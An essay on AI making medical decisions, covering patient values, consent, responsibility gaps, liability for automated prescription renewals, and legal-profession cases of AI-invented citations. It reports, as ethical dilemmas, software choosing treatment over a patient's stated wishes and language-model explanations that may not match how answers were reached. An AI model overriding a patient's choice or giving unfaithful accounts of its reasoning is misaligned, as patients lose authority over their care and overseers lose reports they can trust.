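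The AI pioneer John McCarthy read Weizenbaum's book as a claim that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied this and wrote that he saw no limit to the intelligence a computer might reach. He argued that a computer learns about the world through a different kind of life, so its intelligence will always be alien to some human concerns. He opposed psychotherapy by machine even if it "cured" people, noting that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as objects.

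In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher Moor (1979) replied that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A computer that has never had an infection may still be very good at choosing antibiotics. Moor held that only testing can show how well a computer decides. He would look at its record on decisions that are clearly right or wrong, such as picking the winner of a horse race, and would also examine its justifications when there is no clear standard. His example was MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics by applying more than 200 rules and could explain its advice. Experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

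Recent diagnostic results support Moor on competence. They do not address Weizenbaum's fear about how patients see themselves, since even an accurate machine could affect that. But his fear is also a claim about what happens to people, so researchers could test it. Having software renew a prescription for blood pressure tablets seems unlikely to change anyone's idea of what a human being is, but years of therapy with a machine might.

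Moor proposed one prohibition, that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are or which of them come first. He expected this to rule out very little, because people seldom change their basic goals. In medicine it rules out much more, because many treatment choices depend on the patient's priorities.

### Whose values does the system follow?

A system can set a patient's priorities without anyone noticing, as McDougall (2019) argued in *Computer knows best?* about IBM's Watson for Oncology. The program sorted cancer treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended), and ranked them by disease-free survival. A patient who would give up some months of life to avoid severe side effects received the same ranking as one who wanted to live as long as possible. Neither the patient nor her doctor had much reason to question the ranking,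 because it looked like a medical finding.

Doctors in Taiwan did notice something similar. Watson's advice followed American prescribing habits, while Taiwanese patients often receive lower doses to limit side effects, according to de Boer and Kudina (2022), in *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?*

Watson only gave advice, so a doctor could still ask the patient what she wanted and choose an amber treatment. McDougall thought this came too late, because the patient's values should determine the ranking, not just her response to it. Whether or not McDougall is right, an autonomous system removes that later conversation altogether.

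But McDougall wanted "value-flexible" systems that start from each patient's goals, and she thought they might improve on doctors, many of whom never ask about them. Software can now ask patients about their goals. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* cites a review of 26 studies in which patients often found AI decision aids useful and easy to understand. Clinicians were more worried, mainly about outdated information, missing risk factors and bias.

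Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, doubt that asking patients about their preferences is enough. They imagine Alice, who has advanced cancer and wants to live until her granddaughter's birth in six months. An algorithm that maximizes quality-adjusted years of life recommends palliative care and gives no reason. Neither Alice nor her doctor can tell whether it calculated that chemotherapy would not keep her alive long enough or gave no weight to the birth. A system that asked about her preferences might not help, because designers cannot foresee every event that a patient might want to live for.

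That part of their argument applies mainly to systems that collect preferences in a fixed form. Alice could tell a current language model about her granddaughter's upcoming birth in a sentence, and it could discuss her chances of living until then with and without chemotherapy. Its estimate might be wrong, but the system could take the birth into account.

Muralidharan and colleagues make another argument that would apply to any machine, however capable. They object to a doctor who tells his patient, "Trust me, I have known you for the past thirty years", and chooses her treatment for her, even if he picks the one that suits her best, because the decision belongs to her. A machine that predicted her wishes perfectly and chose for her would also take away her authority over her own treatment. Software can still fit treatment to a patient's values if it shows her how each option serves her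 goals and leaves the choice to her.

Knowing what a patient wants does not always settle what to do. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional 67-year-old with pancreatic cancer who has exhausted two lines of treatment and wants a third, whatever the odds. An AI system that recommends palliative care overrides the patient's wishes, but one that gives the treatment may hasten the patient's death. The paper proposes keeping a profile of each patient's values, updating it as circumstances change, and requiring a person to intervene before high-risk or irreversible actions, though nobody has yet shown that these measures work.

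A doctor would face the same dilemma and might also refuse. But the patient could argue with her, or find another doctor who weighed the risks differently. If every hospital in the region used the same system, a second opinion would probably be the same as the first.

### Must patients be told, and may they refuse?

Software can do much of the work of obtaining consent. It can explain the risks in the patient's own language, answer the same question repeatedly and keep a record of what it told her. A text chat may not reveal that she is frightened or that a relative is pressing her to agree, though adding cameras and voice may reduce this weakness of present systems.

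When a patient cannot consent, someone has to decide whether to treat them anyway. In an emergency, Chinese law allows a hospital to act without consent if it cannot obtain the views of the patient or close relatives, provided that the person in charge or an authorized deputy approves. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* (Zhang, 2026) traces part of this rule to a 2007 case in which a pregnant woman and her fetus died after her husband refused to sign for surgery. The approval requirement makes a named person answerable for the decision, a role that software could not fill.

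Patients also have a claim to know when software is making decisions about their care, even if it makes them well. Zhang explains that courts judge treatment by what a reasonable physician would do, and disclosure by what the patient needed to know. In 1999, a patient in China was left with a drooping eyelid after surgeons removed a growth. Although the treatment was appropriate, the court found against the hospital because failing to disclose the specific risk had denied the patient the chance to decline. By the same reasoning, a machine's good record would not excuse a hospital for failing to tell patients about its use.

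Zhang recommends using the test from an Australian case, *Rogers v Whitaker*, to decide which facts a patient needs. A doctor must volunteer what an ordinary patient would consider important, and must also tell a particular patient what matters to her. An ordinary patient would seemingly consider it important that software alone will make the decision. Nearly 60% of Americans are uncomfortable with their own physician relying on AI, according to a survey cited in Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026). If a patient asks whether software alone will decide, the second part of the test also requires the doctor to tell her.

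In an ethics paper published in August 2026, the American College of Physicians (ACP) recommends "erring on the side of disclosure" while AI is new and patients are worried about it. Doctors need not describe every detail of every model, according to *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (epocrates, 2026), an article about the paper. Zhang warns that doctors might disclose too much to protect themselves, which would make patients anxious and turn consent into a formality.

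Zhang sensibly proposes tying disclosure to how much the system decides by itself. A patient gains nothing from learning that software corrected the spelling in her referral letter. But if she knows that no clinician will see her prescription renewal before she takes the tablets, she has a reason to report her nosebleeds now instead of waiting for her next appointment.

A competent patient may refuse a treatment that would help her, so she may also refuse to let software choose it. That right does not entitle her to any alternative she likes. Patients have never been able to insist that a laboratory count their blood cells by hand. But a right to refuse is little use if the only alternative is a six-month wait, so a hospital that relies on consent has to offer a reasonable way to have a human decide instead. Doctronic's patients can ask for a physician at any point, and the ACP wants a clinician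 to be available whenever AI acts alone.

Moor rejected a general rule that people must always be able to override a computer. He thought that if accidents rose sharply whenever people took over driving from computers, there would be a persuasive case for not letting them take over. That is reasonable for cars, because a bad driver can kill other people, but a patient who turns down the software's decision about her own arthritis mainly puts herself at risk.

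### What an institution can take over

Moor argued that people who use computers to make decisions have a continuing responsibility to ask what evidence there is that the computer is competent, and why it is better to use it than a person. An individual doctor can rarely answer these questions, because she sees too few cases to measure rare serious errors and the developer will probably not show her its training data. A hospital has a better chance of answering them, and a regulator has a better chance than a hospital.

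An institution can therefore take over from the doctor the decision to delegate and the job of setting limits, but neither should pass to the software. A hospital that let a system determine which cases the system was fit to decide would have to assume its competence in order to establish it. Setting the threshold for a referral also involves choosing between values, the kind of choice Moor reserved for people. Software can still run the tests and enforce the limits. A hospital might also let it tighten those limits when errors rise, as long as only people can loosen them.

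The doctor still has a smaller duty to notice when the software is wrong for a particular patient. She can fulfill it only if the hospital lets her take the case back.

An institution is also well placed to tell patients about errors, because one software fault can affect hundreds of patients whom no individual doctor could trace. Software could search the logs and message each of them within the hour.

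An automated letter informing a patient of harm is not an apology, because apologizing means accepting responsibility and promising to put things right, which a hospital can do but software cannot. If the harm is serious, someone from the hospital should also speak to the patient, who will have questions the letter does not answer. The duty to inform the patient should not rest with the software company, which has a commercial reason to stay quiet.

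### What needs a person

Weizenbaum warned in 1972 that no human would be responsible any longer for "what the machine says", and that people would have no basis for challenging it. He was too pessimistic about explanations, since within a few years MYCIN could produce them for its advice. Current language models can generate an explanation for almost anything, though it may not match how they reached the answer.

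If software stops a patient's medication, she may want to know not only the medical reason but also who thought it acceptable to let software decide this, and whether that person will reconsider. Someone answerable for the decision needs to respond to these questions. Even more accurate software would not be answerable, because it would still have nothing to lose.

A legislature could change part of this by giving software legal standing and its own money. Courts already hold companies to account, although companies are not human. Zhang rejects legal standing for medical AI. Even if software had it, a fine would deter carelessness only if someone behind the software felt the loss. An institution can accept legal responsibility for a decision, but it still needs someone to talk to the patient. That person must have the power to reverse the decision, because reading the software's explanation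 aloud gives the patient nothing new.

Loyalty is hard to delegate for a different reason. Suppose a hospital saves money whenever patients go home a day early, and a manager slightly raises the risk threshold at which the discharge software keeps a patient in the hospital. The software will apply the new threshold to every patient that night. A doctor might refuse to apply it, on the grounds that her duty is to put the patient first. The hospital cannot take over this duty entirely, because its own interest conflicts with the patient's.

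Doctors are not always loyal either. Some earn more if they operate, an incentive that software does not have, and Cigna's doctors signed denials without opening the files. Developers could also train a system to reject instructions that harm patients. But whoever controls the system can retrain it, and the patient cannot tell whether they have. Regular audits of the settings would help, especially if some of the people who see the patients were also free to object.

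The need for kind words is not enough to justify keeping a person with a patient whose treatment has failed, because chatbots can write them too. In comparisons of written answers to medical questions, readers, including patients, have rated chatbots' replies as more empathic than doctors'. It is easy to outdo a doctor who writes in a hurry, but most patients have met doctors like that. A chatbot is also available at three in the morning, when a dying patient may be most afraid and no doctor will come.

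A doctor who sits with a patient after the last treatment has failed gives up time she could have spent elsewhere, and she has come to know this patient. Many people value that apart from anything she says. If they are right, better software will not replace it, because they value another person's choice to stay. Some patients will disagree and prefer a machine's patient replies to a doctor's awkwardness. They should be free to choose the machine, but a hospital should not make that choice for them by leaving no person to call.

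### What physicians' organizations claim

The professional bodies assign most of these duties to physicians. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework published in August, lists five enduring responsibilities:

- Preserve trust through human connection.
- Demonstrate and promote clinical judgment.
- Lead the evolution of medical practice.
- Steward the responsible use of technology.
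- Advance the profession.

The AMA expects individual tasks to change and accepts that some will pass to other clinicians, patients or technology. Medical Economics' *Physicians have 5 responsibilities that AI will not replace* (2026) presents the AMA's list of responsibilities alongside five tasks at which Emanuel and his coauthors expect AI to outperform doctors, such as diagnosing and choosing tests. The AMA's list consists of duties rather than tasks, so the two lists overlap less than the public argument suggests.

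The AMA and Emanuel's group disagree about clinical judgment. For the AMA, it includes weighing evidence, handling uncertainty and balancing risks, which Emanuel's group expects machines to do better than doctors. That prediction can be tested. The AMA also includes accountability, which no test of accuracy could transfer to a machine. A doctor can be accountable without doing the weighing herself, just as mine owners and school authorities in English law can remain responsible for duties they have others carry out. The AMA obscures this by putting accountability and weighing under one heading.

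Since 2017, the World Medical Association's Declaration of Geneva, a modern version of the Hippocratic oath, has included a pledge to respect the patient's "autonomy and dignity". A doctor can keep that pledge while using software, as long as the patient still makes the decisions that are hers to make.

ACP (2024) recommended that AI should not replace physicians' decisions. Its 2026 paper, as summarized by Psychiatric Times, adds three reasons: AI cannot be accountable to patients, appreciate a patient's values over time, or form a therapeutic alliance. The point about accountability holds for any machine with nothing of its own to lose. The point about values applies to systems that forget the patient between visits, but a system with a long memory might know her wishes better than a doctor she sees twice a year. The point about the therapeutic alliance, the working bond between patient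 and clinician, holds only in part. Patients may well feel such a bond with software, but it would be one-sided if the software had no stake in how they fared.

The ACP does not rule out autonomous AI, but it wants such systems to be rare and confined to simple, low-risk decisions, epocrates reports. Nolla's acne creams might qualify, while Doctronic's renewals of blood thinners would not. A good reason for this limit is that there is still little evidence about rare serious errors, which do the most damage in high-risk decisions. None of the duties that need a person explains the limit, since a hospital can answer for a dangerous decision as well as for a trivial one. The case for it would weaken if large trials showed that the software made fewer serious errors than doctors do.

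## Who answers when the machine is wrong?

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that physicians reviewing Doctronic's renewals found 13 that raised safety concerns and on which both reviewers disagreed with the software. Doctronic has reported no adverse events. As long as a physician approves every renewal in advance, the physician can catch mistakes like these before they reach patients. Once the software works alone, some will reach patients, who may want an explanation, compensation and someone to blame. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone deserves the blame, and courts will have to decide who owes compensation.

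### The responsibility gap

People usually blame someone for harm only if she could have foreseen it and prevented it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a learning machine causes harm, there may be no such person. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, traces the debate back to this argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. When an ordinary machine fails, people trace the failure to its designer, owner or operator, because they control how it works.
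2. A machine that learns from experience can act in ways that none of them programmed, so none of them may have enough knowledge or control to deserve the blame.
3. The machine cannot deserve blame either.
4. Society must therefore accept some harm for which nobody is responsible, or do without such machines.

The second step is weaker for much medical software than for a robot that learns while in use. Developers often freeze a model before release, change it only through updates, and can test each version. But even the developer of a frozen language model does not choose its individual answers, and may never have considered the combination of drugs that it mishandles.

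A European Commission report on self-driving vehicles, which Danaher discusses, divides the problem into five gaps. After an accident, there may be nobody to explain it, nobody to blame and nobody to pay. Before an accident, there may be nobody with a duty to prevent harm and nobody who makes a habit of taking responsibility. Separating these gaps is useful because a law can make a company pay even if no one in it deserves blame.

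One reply to Matthias is that whoever deploys the machine is responsible for the risk. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that people can be responsible for others whom they supervise and direct, even without controlling each act, and that the same holds for machines. A company that renews 100,000 prescriptions by software cannot foresee which patient will bleed, but it knows that some renewals will be wrong, and it earns money from all of them. That is a good reason to make the company explain its errors and pay for the harm, but a weaker reason to blame it if it tested carefully and its software harms fewer patients than doctors do.

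Society can also assign responsibility in advance. Iong (2026) proposes in *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* that every use of AI in health care should have a clearly responsible person or organization. That party can buy insurance and has a reason to prevent errors. But naming someone does not give her knowledge of the system or control over it. A physician who answers for prescription renewals she never sees may only be a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for the system's errors.

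Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. He argues that if the harm traces back to a person, that person is responsible, and otherwise blaming anyone would be a mistake. On this view, a patient hurt by an error that nobody could have prevented is like one who has an unforeseeable allergic reaction. That may be right about blame, but it doesn't settle who should pay the patient's hospital bills.

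Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome, because some choices are tragic. A physician may be able to save an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old, but not both. Whichever she saves, she fails the other, whom she also had a duty to help. She can persuade herself that there was no real conflict, make the choice and live with it, or hand the choice to someone else. Handing it to another person moves the burden to that person. A machine feels no burden, so delegating to it could spare everyone, provided nobody insists on finding someone to hold responsible.

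Danaher claims this only for some cases and concedes that some designs make the burden heavier. Whoever decides how triage software weighs age against the chance of survival has already made part of the tragic choice for every later patient. The argument is also little defense for a company whose software renews a blood thinner for someone who is bleeding. No duties conflict in that case, because there was a safer option and the software missed it.

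### One wrong renewal

Suppose a woman in Utah takes apixaban, a blood thinner on Doctronic's list. For a sore knee, she has started taking ibuprofen every day, which makes bleeding more likely. The software renews the apixaban without detecting the ibuprofen, and no physician checks the renewal. Three weeks later she is in the hospital with a bleeding stomach ulcer.

If her own physician had made this mistake, she would know where to complain. In a JAMA Internal Medicine article that Nonalgorithmic summarizes, Jaiswal and colleagues describe a short line of responsibility: a named clinician, a license, a board and a malpractice insurer. With automated renewal, the line runs through the developer, a physician who reviewed earlier requests, the state agency, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service.

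An injured patient could bring a malpractice claim against the physician, a negligence claim against the company that runs the service, or a product liability claim against the developer. Doctronic both developed the system and runs the service, while its physicians work through affiliated practices. For any of these claims, the patient must prove that the mistake caused her injury, and American courts usually require her to show that this is more than 50% likely.

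That can be difficult even when the mistake is obvious. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of every 1,000 patients like her would have a serious bleed on apixaban alone, and 50 would if they also took ibuprofen. Ibuprofen accounts for 30 of those 50 bleeds, so there is a 60% chance that it caused hers. But the software's error was failing to refer her. If there is an 80% chance that a physician would have noticed the ibuprofen and stopped it, the chance that a referral would have prevented the bleed is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. She would lose on these figures alone, but evidence about her own case, such as earlier bleeds or what the physician did for similar patients, could raise or lower the 48%.

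She also needs to know what the software asked and what she answered. The agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy exempts Doctronic's software from a telehealth rule that would require it to keep each patient's medical record and make it available to her. But the company promises in its proposal to log every decision point for review. If the log shows that she denied taking painkillers, her claim is much weaker.

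### The terms of service

The patient's contract with Doctronic also affects what she can claim. In May 2026 its terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The terms also denied any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. A renewal costs $4, so a patient who had used the service only for renewals could have claimed about $200 for a hospital stay.

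The office objected that Doctronic was in practice exercising the kind of clinical judgment that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. It asked the company to delete the malpractice clause without replacing it, and to stop applying the other two provisions to renewals. Doctronic has since changed its *Terms of Service*.

| | Terms in May 2026 | Current terms for Utah renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Malpractice | The company denies liability | No denial; each renewal counts as the named physician's practice of medicine |
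| Doctor–patient relationship | None | Exists with the named physician, even if nobody reviews the renewal |
| Cap on damages | The greater of $200 or six months of fees | The limits of the applicable insurance |

The $200 cap now covers only other services, such as the free chatbot. In November, Nonalgorithmic still reported, citing Jaiswal and colleagues, that the terms denied a physician–patient relationship. The terms no longer deny one for Utah renewals.

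American courts might not have enforced the old terms anyway. In 1963 California's Supreme Court struck down a hospital's requirement that patients give up negligence claims before treatment. But a clause that a court would reject can still deter an injured patient from calling a lawyer, so removing it was worthwhile.

How much the new cap protects her depends on the insurance. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, a page on its website, states that the program carries medical malpractice insurance. The company calls its policy the first of its kind, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). The terms do not give the policy's limits, and the state's agreement requires adequate financial resources but no minimum insurance. The terms limit the company's "aggregate liability", which matters because one software fault can injure many people.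 If a fault harmed 30 patients and the policy paid at most $3 million in total, they might receive only $100,000 each.

Doctronic kept its arbitration clause, which the office had not asked it to remove. The patient must take any dispute with the company to a private arbitrator, unless her claim is small enough for a small claims court, and she cannot join a class action. She can opt out by writing to the company within 30 days of registering or accepting the terms. If the woman with the ulcer registered on the day of her renewal, she has about nine days left to opt out when she reaches the hospital. Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit, but it usually gives her less access to the company's documents, and it sets no precedent for later patients.

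### The claim against the physician

To win a malpractice claim, the patient must show that the physician owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably careful physician, and so caused her injury. She will normally need another physician to testify about that standard. The current terms make the duty of care easy to show, because they state that a physician–patient relationship exists.

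The second is harder, because the named physician did nothing on the day of the renewal. The patient would have to argue that it was careless to put a physician's name to a protocol that let software renew apixaban in this way. If reasonable physicians would have accepted the same protocol, the claim fails. The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for problems with it, but Michelle Mello told Marketplace that it is unclear whether the company behind the AI is too. The courts have not settled the question, mostly because no one has brought it before them.

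The state's promise not to discipline the named physicians does not affect patients' legal remedies. The promise covers only physicians who do not interact directly with a patient or another health care provider. This condition presumably keeps ordinary discipline in place for ordinary care, but a named physician who phones a patient about a worrying renewal may lose the protection, which is a bad incentive. The agreements for Utah's three newer pilots also provide relief from state enforcement but do not protect against lawsuits or change the professional standard of care, according to Holland & Knight.

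### The claim against the company

A company is generally liable for its employees' negligence, but software cannot be negligent, so even a non-delegable duty would not be enough to make the company liable. The patient must show that people at Doctronic were careless in how they tested the software, set its limits or monitored it.

The screening questions that the state proposed in May for patients on apixaban could be the patient's best evidence, because they cover anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen. If Doctronic had left out the painkiller question after receiving that advice, she could argue that the company knew about an easy precaution and did not take it.

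The patient's claim is much weaker if the software asked the relevant question, she answered truthfully and the software mishandled her answer. She would then have to show that reasonable testing would have revealed the fault. A company could review 1,250 cases, find no serious errors and still have a system that makes a serious error in one of every 500 cases. If the company tested as thoroughly as a careful company would and still missed the fault, it was not negligent, and the patient bears the loss.

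### The claim against the developer

Product liability is meant for such cases. Under its strict form, the patient does not have to prove that anyone was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect injured her.

A plaintiff who claims strict liability must first persuade the court that the software is a product. American courts have often treated software as a service or as information, which strict liability does not cover. This is changing. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI to go ahead.

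She must also prove a defect, and one wrong answer is not enough. Courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. Doctronic could argue that its design is reasonable overall because the software makes fewer serious errors than doctors do. But software that is safer than doctors on average can still lack an obvious safeguard, so her best reply would be to propose a specific, inexpensive one, such as a fixed rule that blocks every apixaban renewal until the patient has answered the question about painkillers.

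Iong also points out that the developer of a system that keeps learning after the sale may argue that the product was sound when it left the company. That argument would be weak for Doctronic, because it runs its own software and controls the updates.

The patient might also sue the maker of apixaban for failing to warn her. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug company has to warn only the physician, who understands the drug and deals with the patient directly. *A New Intermediary* (2025), an article by the law firm Winston & Strawn, suggests that the same reasoning could apply to AI acting on its own. This would be fair to patients only if the company behind the software also took on the physician's duty to pass on the warning. Otherwise the drug company could meet its obligation by sending the warning to a program, and nobody would have to tell the patient.

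### Europe's new rules

The European Union has settled some of these questions in its revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, which applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. The old directive, from 1985, still covers earlier products, and lawyers have long disputed whether it includes software that comes without a physical device. The new directive defines software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud. It exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

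A European patient still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but the directive helps her in several ways:

- **Evidence.** If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- **Complexity.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.
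- **Changes after sale.** The court considers how the product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A manufacturer that still controls the software also answers for faulty updates and for failing to supply safety updates.
- **Contracts.** A company cannot limit or exclude this liability in its terms, so neither a $200 cap nor one tied to its insurance would bind her.

The logs would matter as much in Europe as in Utah, but a European patient would have a stronger right to see them. Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, so a wrong answer does not by itself prove a defect. Judges will have to decide how much safety people are entitled to expect from a system that is usually right. A manufacturer can also avoid liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member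 states may restrict this defense.

The directive does not cover claims that a physician or hospital was careless, which national law governs. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. A patient may therefore find it easier to sue the developer than the hospital that chose the software and ignored its warnings.

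### Who should pay?

Liability also affects how much a company spends on safety. Suppose software causes one injury in every 10,000 renewals and fair compensation averages $100,000. If the company pays in full, injuries cost it $10 per renewal, more than the $4 it charges. It must make the software safer, raise the price or stop offering renewals. With a $200 cap, the same injuries cost it two cents per renewal. Preventing nine in ten of these injuries would save the company $9 per renewal under full liability and less than two cents under the cap.

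The incentives differ according to who pays.

| Who pays | What this encourages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The physician | Checking the software's advice | She cannot repair the software, and may follow it mainly to avoid blame |
| The developer | Testing, and correcting a fault for every patient at once | It has little control over how clinics use the product |
| The clinic or hospital | Choosing software carefully and monitoring it | Fear of claims may keep useful software out |
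| A no-fault fund | Reporting injuries, because nobody has to prove carelessness | Careless companies pay no more than careful ones, unless contributions depend on their records |

The physician is a poor choice to hold responsible for automated decisions she does not see. Even when software only advises, she may face a claim for following bad advice or, as the software becomes standard, for ignoring good advice. Iong warns that this could push physicians to defer to the machine against their own judgment.

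Iong would keep the physician responsible when AI assists her and place more liability on organizations as systems become more autonomous, with insurance and continued monitoring. This helps the patient, who can claim against a solvent organization without working out whether the software or the clinic's use of it was at fault. The clinic can then try to recover the money from the developer. But small clinics may lack the bargaining power to secure that right in their contracts, and they would then bear the cost even when only the developer could have prevented the error.

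Strict liability for machines can also favor the more dangerous option. Suppose that software injures one patient in every 10,000 renewals and doctors injure two, but doctors pay only when they were negligent, which is true of a quarter of the injuries they cause. At $100,000 per injury, liability costs the software's owner $10 per renewal and the doctors $5. A clinic that considered only its liability would choose the doctors. This is a serious objection to holding machines to a stricter rule than people, though lower running costs could offset some of the difference for the software's owner.

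A no-fault scheme that covered both would remove the distortion. New Zealand has had one for decades. People injured by treatment are paid without having to prove that anyone was careless, and in return they generally cannot sue for compensation. The United States has a narrower scheme for vaccines, funded by a tax on each dose. A similar charge on each automated decision could fund compensation for injuries that nobody could reasonably have prevented. If the charge rose with a company's record of harm, the company would still have a reason to improve.

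A fund could compensate the woman with the ulcer without telling her why the software renewed her apixaban, and the company could pay its charge without finding out why. A no-fault scheme would therefore need a separate duty to investigate each serious injury, tell the patient what went wrong and correct the software.

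## What do law, arbitration and engineering allow?

No court has yet decided who is liable for a wrong automated prescription, but judges have sanctioned many lawyers for filing documents that contained software errors. Engineers have used software for their calculations for decades and still sign for the results. In law and engineering, as in medicine, a licensed person is responsible for the work she delegates, but the three professions differ in how closely she must supervise it.

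### What American lawyers owe

The American Bar Association writes model rules of conduct, which most states have adopted in some form. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), its ethics committee applied them to generative AI. The duty of competence requires a lawyer to reasonably understand what her particular tool can and cannot do, though she need not be an expert in AI. She must also check its output as thoroughly as the tool and the task require.

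The committee gives the example of a tool that summarizes a large set of contracts. If a lawyer has read a smaller batch, compared it with the tool's summaries and found them accurate, she does not necessarily have to read the rest. This is a sensible way to delegate, but the opinion sets no size for the batch. By the rule of three, 60 accurate summaries would show only that the error rate is probably below 5%, which is little assurance if one missed clause could cause a merger to fail.

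Partners and managers have a duty to supervise, which requires them to set clear policies on AI, train their staff, and make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers and assistants comply. The committee also said that a lawyer may not rely solely on AI for work that calls for her professional judgment, a limit similar to the one in the nursing rules. The opinion is advisory, and each state can interpret its own rules differently.

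### Invented cases

The leading English decision on false citations is the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which covers two lawsuits. In one, a homeless man wanted a London council to house him while it reviewed his case. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that did not exist. She also wrote that a statute required the council to house him, when it only permitted this. When the council's solicitor asked for copies of the cases, the man's law centre sent a reply, drafted by the barrister, that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors".

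A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. The barrister denied using AI, apart from summaries that might have appeared in her internet searches, and the High Court never established where the fake cases came from. In its view, she had either cited them deliberately or used AI and lied about it. Either would be contempt of court, which can carry two years in prison. The court referred her to her regulator but did not start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and others might have failed to supervise her.

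In the other lawsuit, a client claiming £89.4 million used AI for legal research, and his solicitor relied on it without checking. Eighteen of the 45 citations submitted to the court were to cases that did not exist, including one attributed to the judge who was reading them.

The High Court held that lawyers must check AI research against an authoritative source, such as the official law reports, just as they must check a trainee's work. The duty applies even if somebody else used the AI. The judges did not think telling a tool to give no answer when unsure would reduce the risk much, so they would not accept abstention as a substitute for checking.

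The reply about cosmetic errors appeared to be the work of a paralegal at the law centre. After seeing the internal emails, the High Court cleared her because she had followed her supervisor's instructions, and it referred the supervisor to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA). The paralegal, who was nearest the failure, avoided becoming a moral crumple zone only because the court could read the law centre's private records.

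Some sanctions have since been harsher. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations, after concluding that fines were not deterring the practice. In England, the Solicitors Regulation Authority received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the New Law Journal, and some investigations are still open. That is a small number for a profession of well over 150,000 solicitors, but it includes only cases that somebody noticed and reported.

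The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice published in August, tells solicitors that relying on an AI tool's output is no defense. It says supervisors may also be in breach if they fail to review work properly and false citations reach a court as a result. The notice cites a 2026 family case in which a judge found that an unregistered barrister had unintentionally misled the court with material invented by AI.

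Anyone with access to a legal database can find out in minutes that a case is invented. The barrister's other mistake, describing a power to provide housing as a duty, is harder to spot because the statute is real. As legal software stops inventing cases, a larger share of its remaining errors will probably be of this kind, and a lawyer who checks only whether each citation exists will miss them.

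### Must a solicitor check everything?

English law allows only authorized people, such as solicitors, to conduct litigation, which includes starting a claim. Anyone else who does so commits a crime. Law firms have nonetheless long let experienced clerks start routine claims. In September 2025 a High Court judge ruled that unauthorized staff may support a solicitor who is conducting a case but may not conduct it themselves, even under supervision. Under that ruling, many firms appeared to have been breaking the criminal law for years.

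The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling about six months later in *CILEX and others v Mazur and others* (2026). The judges distinguished the tasks of litigation from the responsibility for them. Staff may perform any of the tasks on a solicitor's behalf if the solicitor directs and controls the work and remains responsible for it. The solicitor also keeps her duties to act independently, maintain proper standards, serve the client's interests and help the court do justice.

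In *Mazur*, the Court of Appeal rejected the initial argument of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, that a solicitor must approve every claim before it goes out. The court accepted that some work needs approval in advance, but held that regular meetings and checking a sample of the files may be enough for routine work. There will be no further appeal, according to Coupland (2026), who heads the institute of legal executives that won the case.

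Solicitors can therefore delegate more than American nurses can. But the unauthorized person must, as one of the appeal judges put it, "in truth" be acting for the authorized one. Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* reports that the SRA has warned it may take action if unauthorized staff in practice set the strategy or make the main decisions in a case.

The SRA's *Effective supervision*, revised after the ruling, describes an imaginary firm where six paralegals advise home buyers from a template. The developer changes its standard lease, but nobody updates the template, and the supervising partner doesn't check the letters that go out. Clients receive wrong advice for more than five years, and the firm is fined £15,000. People who follow a template can repeat a mistake as uniformly as software does. The SRA recommends that supervisors also sample work that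 employees did not bring to them, much as a hospital should check cases its software did not refer.

The Mazur ruling concerns people, and the court did not consider software. Its reasoning could extend to software, because a solicitor can set a program's limits and sample its work as she would a clerk's. But a program does not risk losing its job, as a clerk does. The SRA's guidance calls for "appropriate human review" of work produced with AI but does not specify whether reviewing a sample would be enough.

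### A law firm built on AI

By then the SRA had already authorized a firm that depends on the answer. Garfield.Law helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. A commercial litigator and a quantum physicist founded it, and it had five employees when the SRA announced the authorization in May 2025, the Law Gazette reported. The SRA described the terms:

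- **What it may do.** The software guides a client through the small claims process up to trial.
- **What it may not do.** It cannot propose case law, where the risk of invention is high, and it takes no step that the client has not approved.
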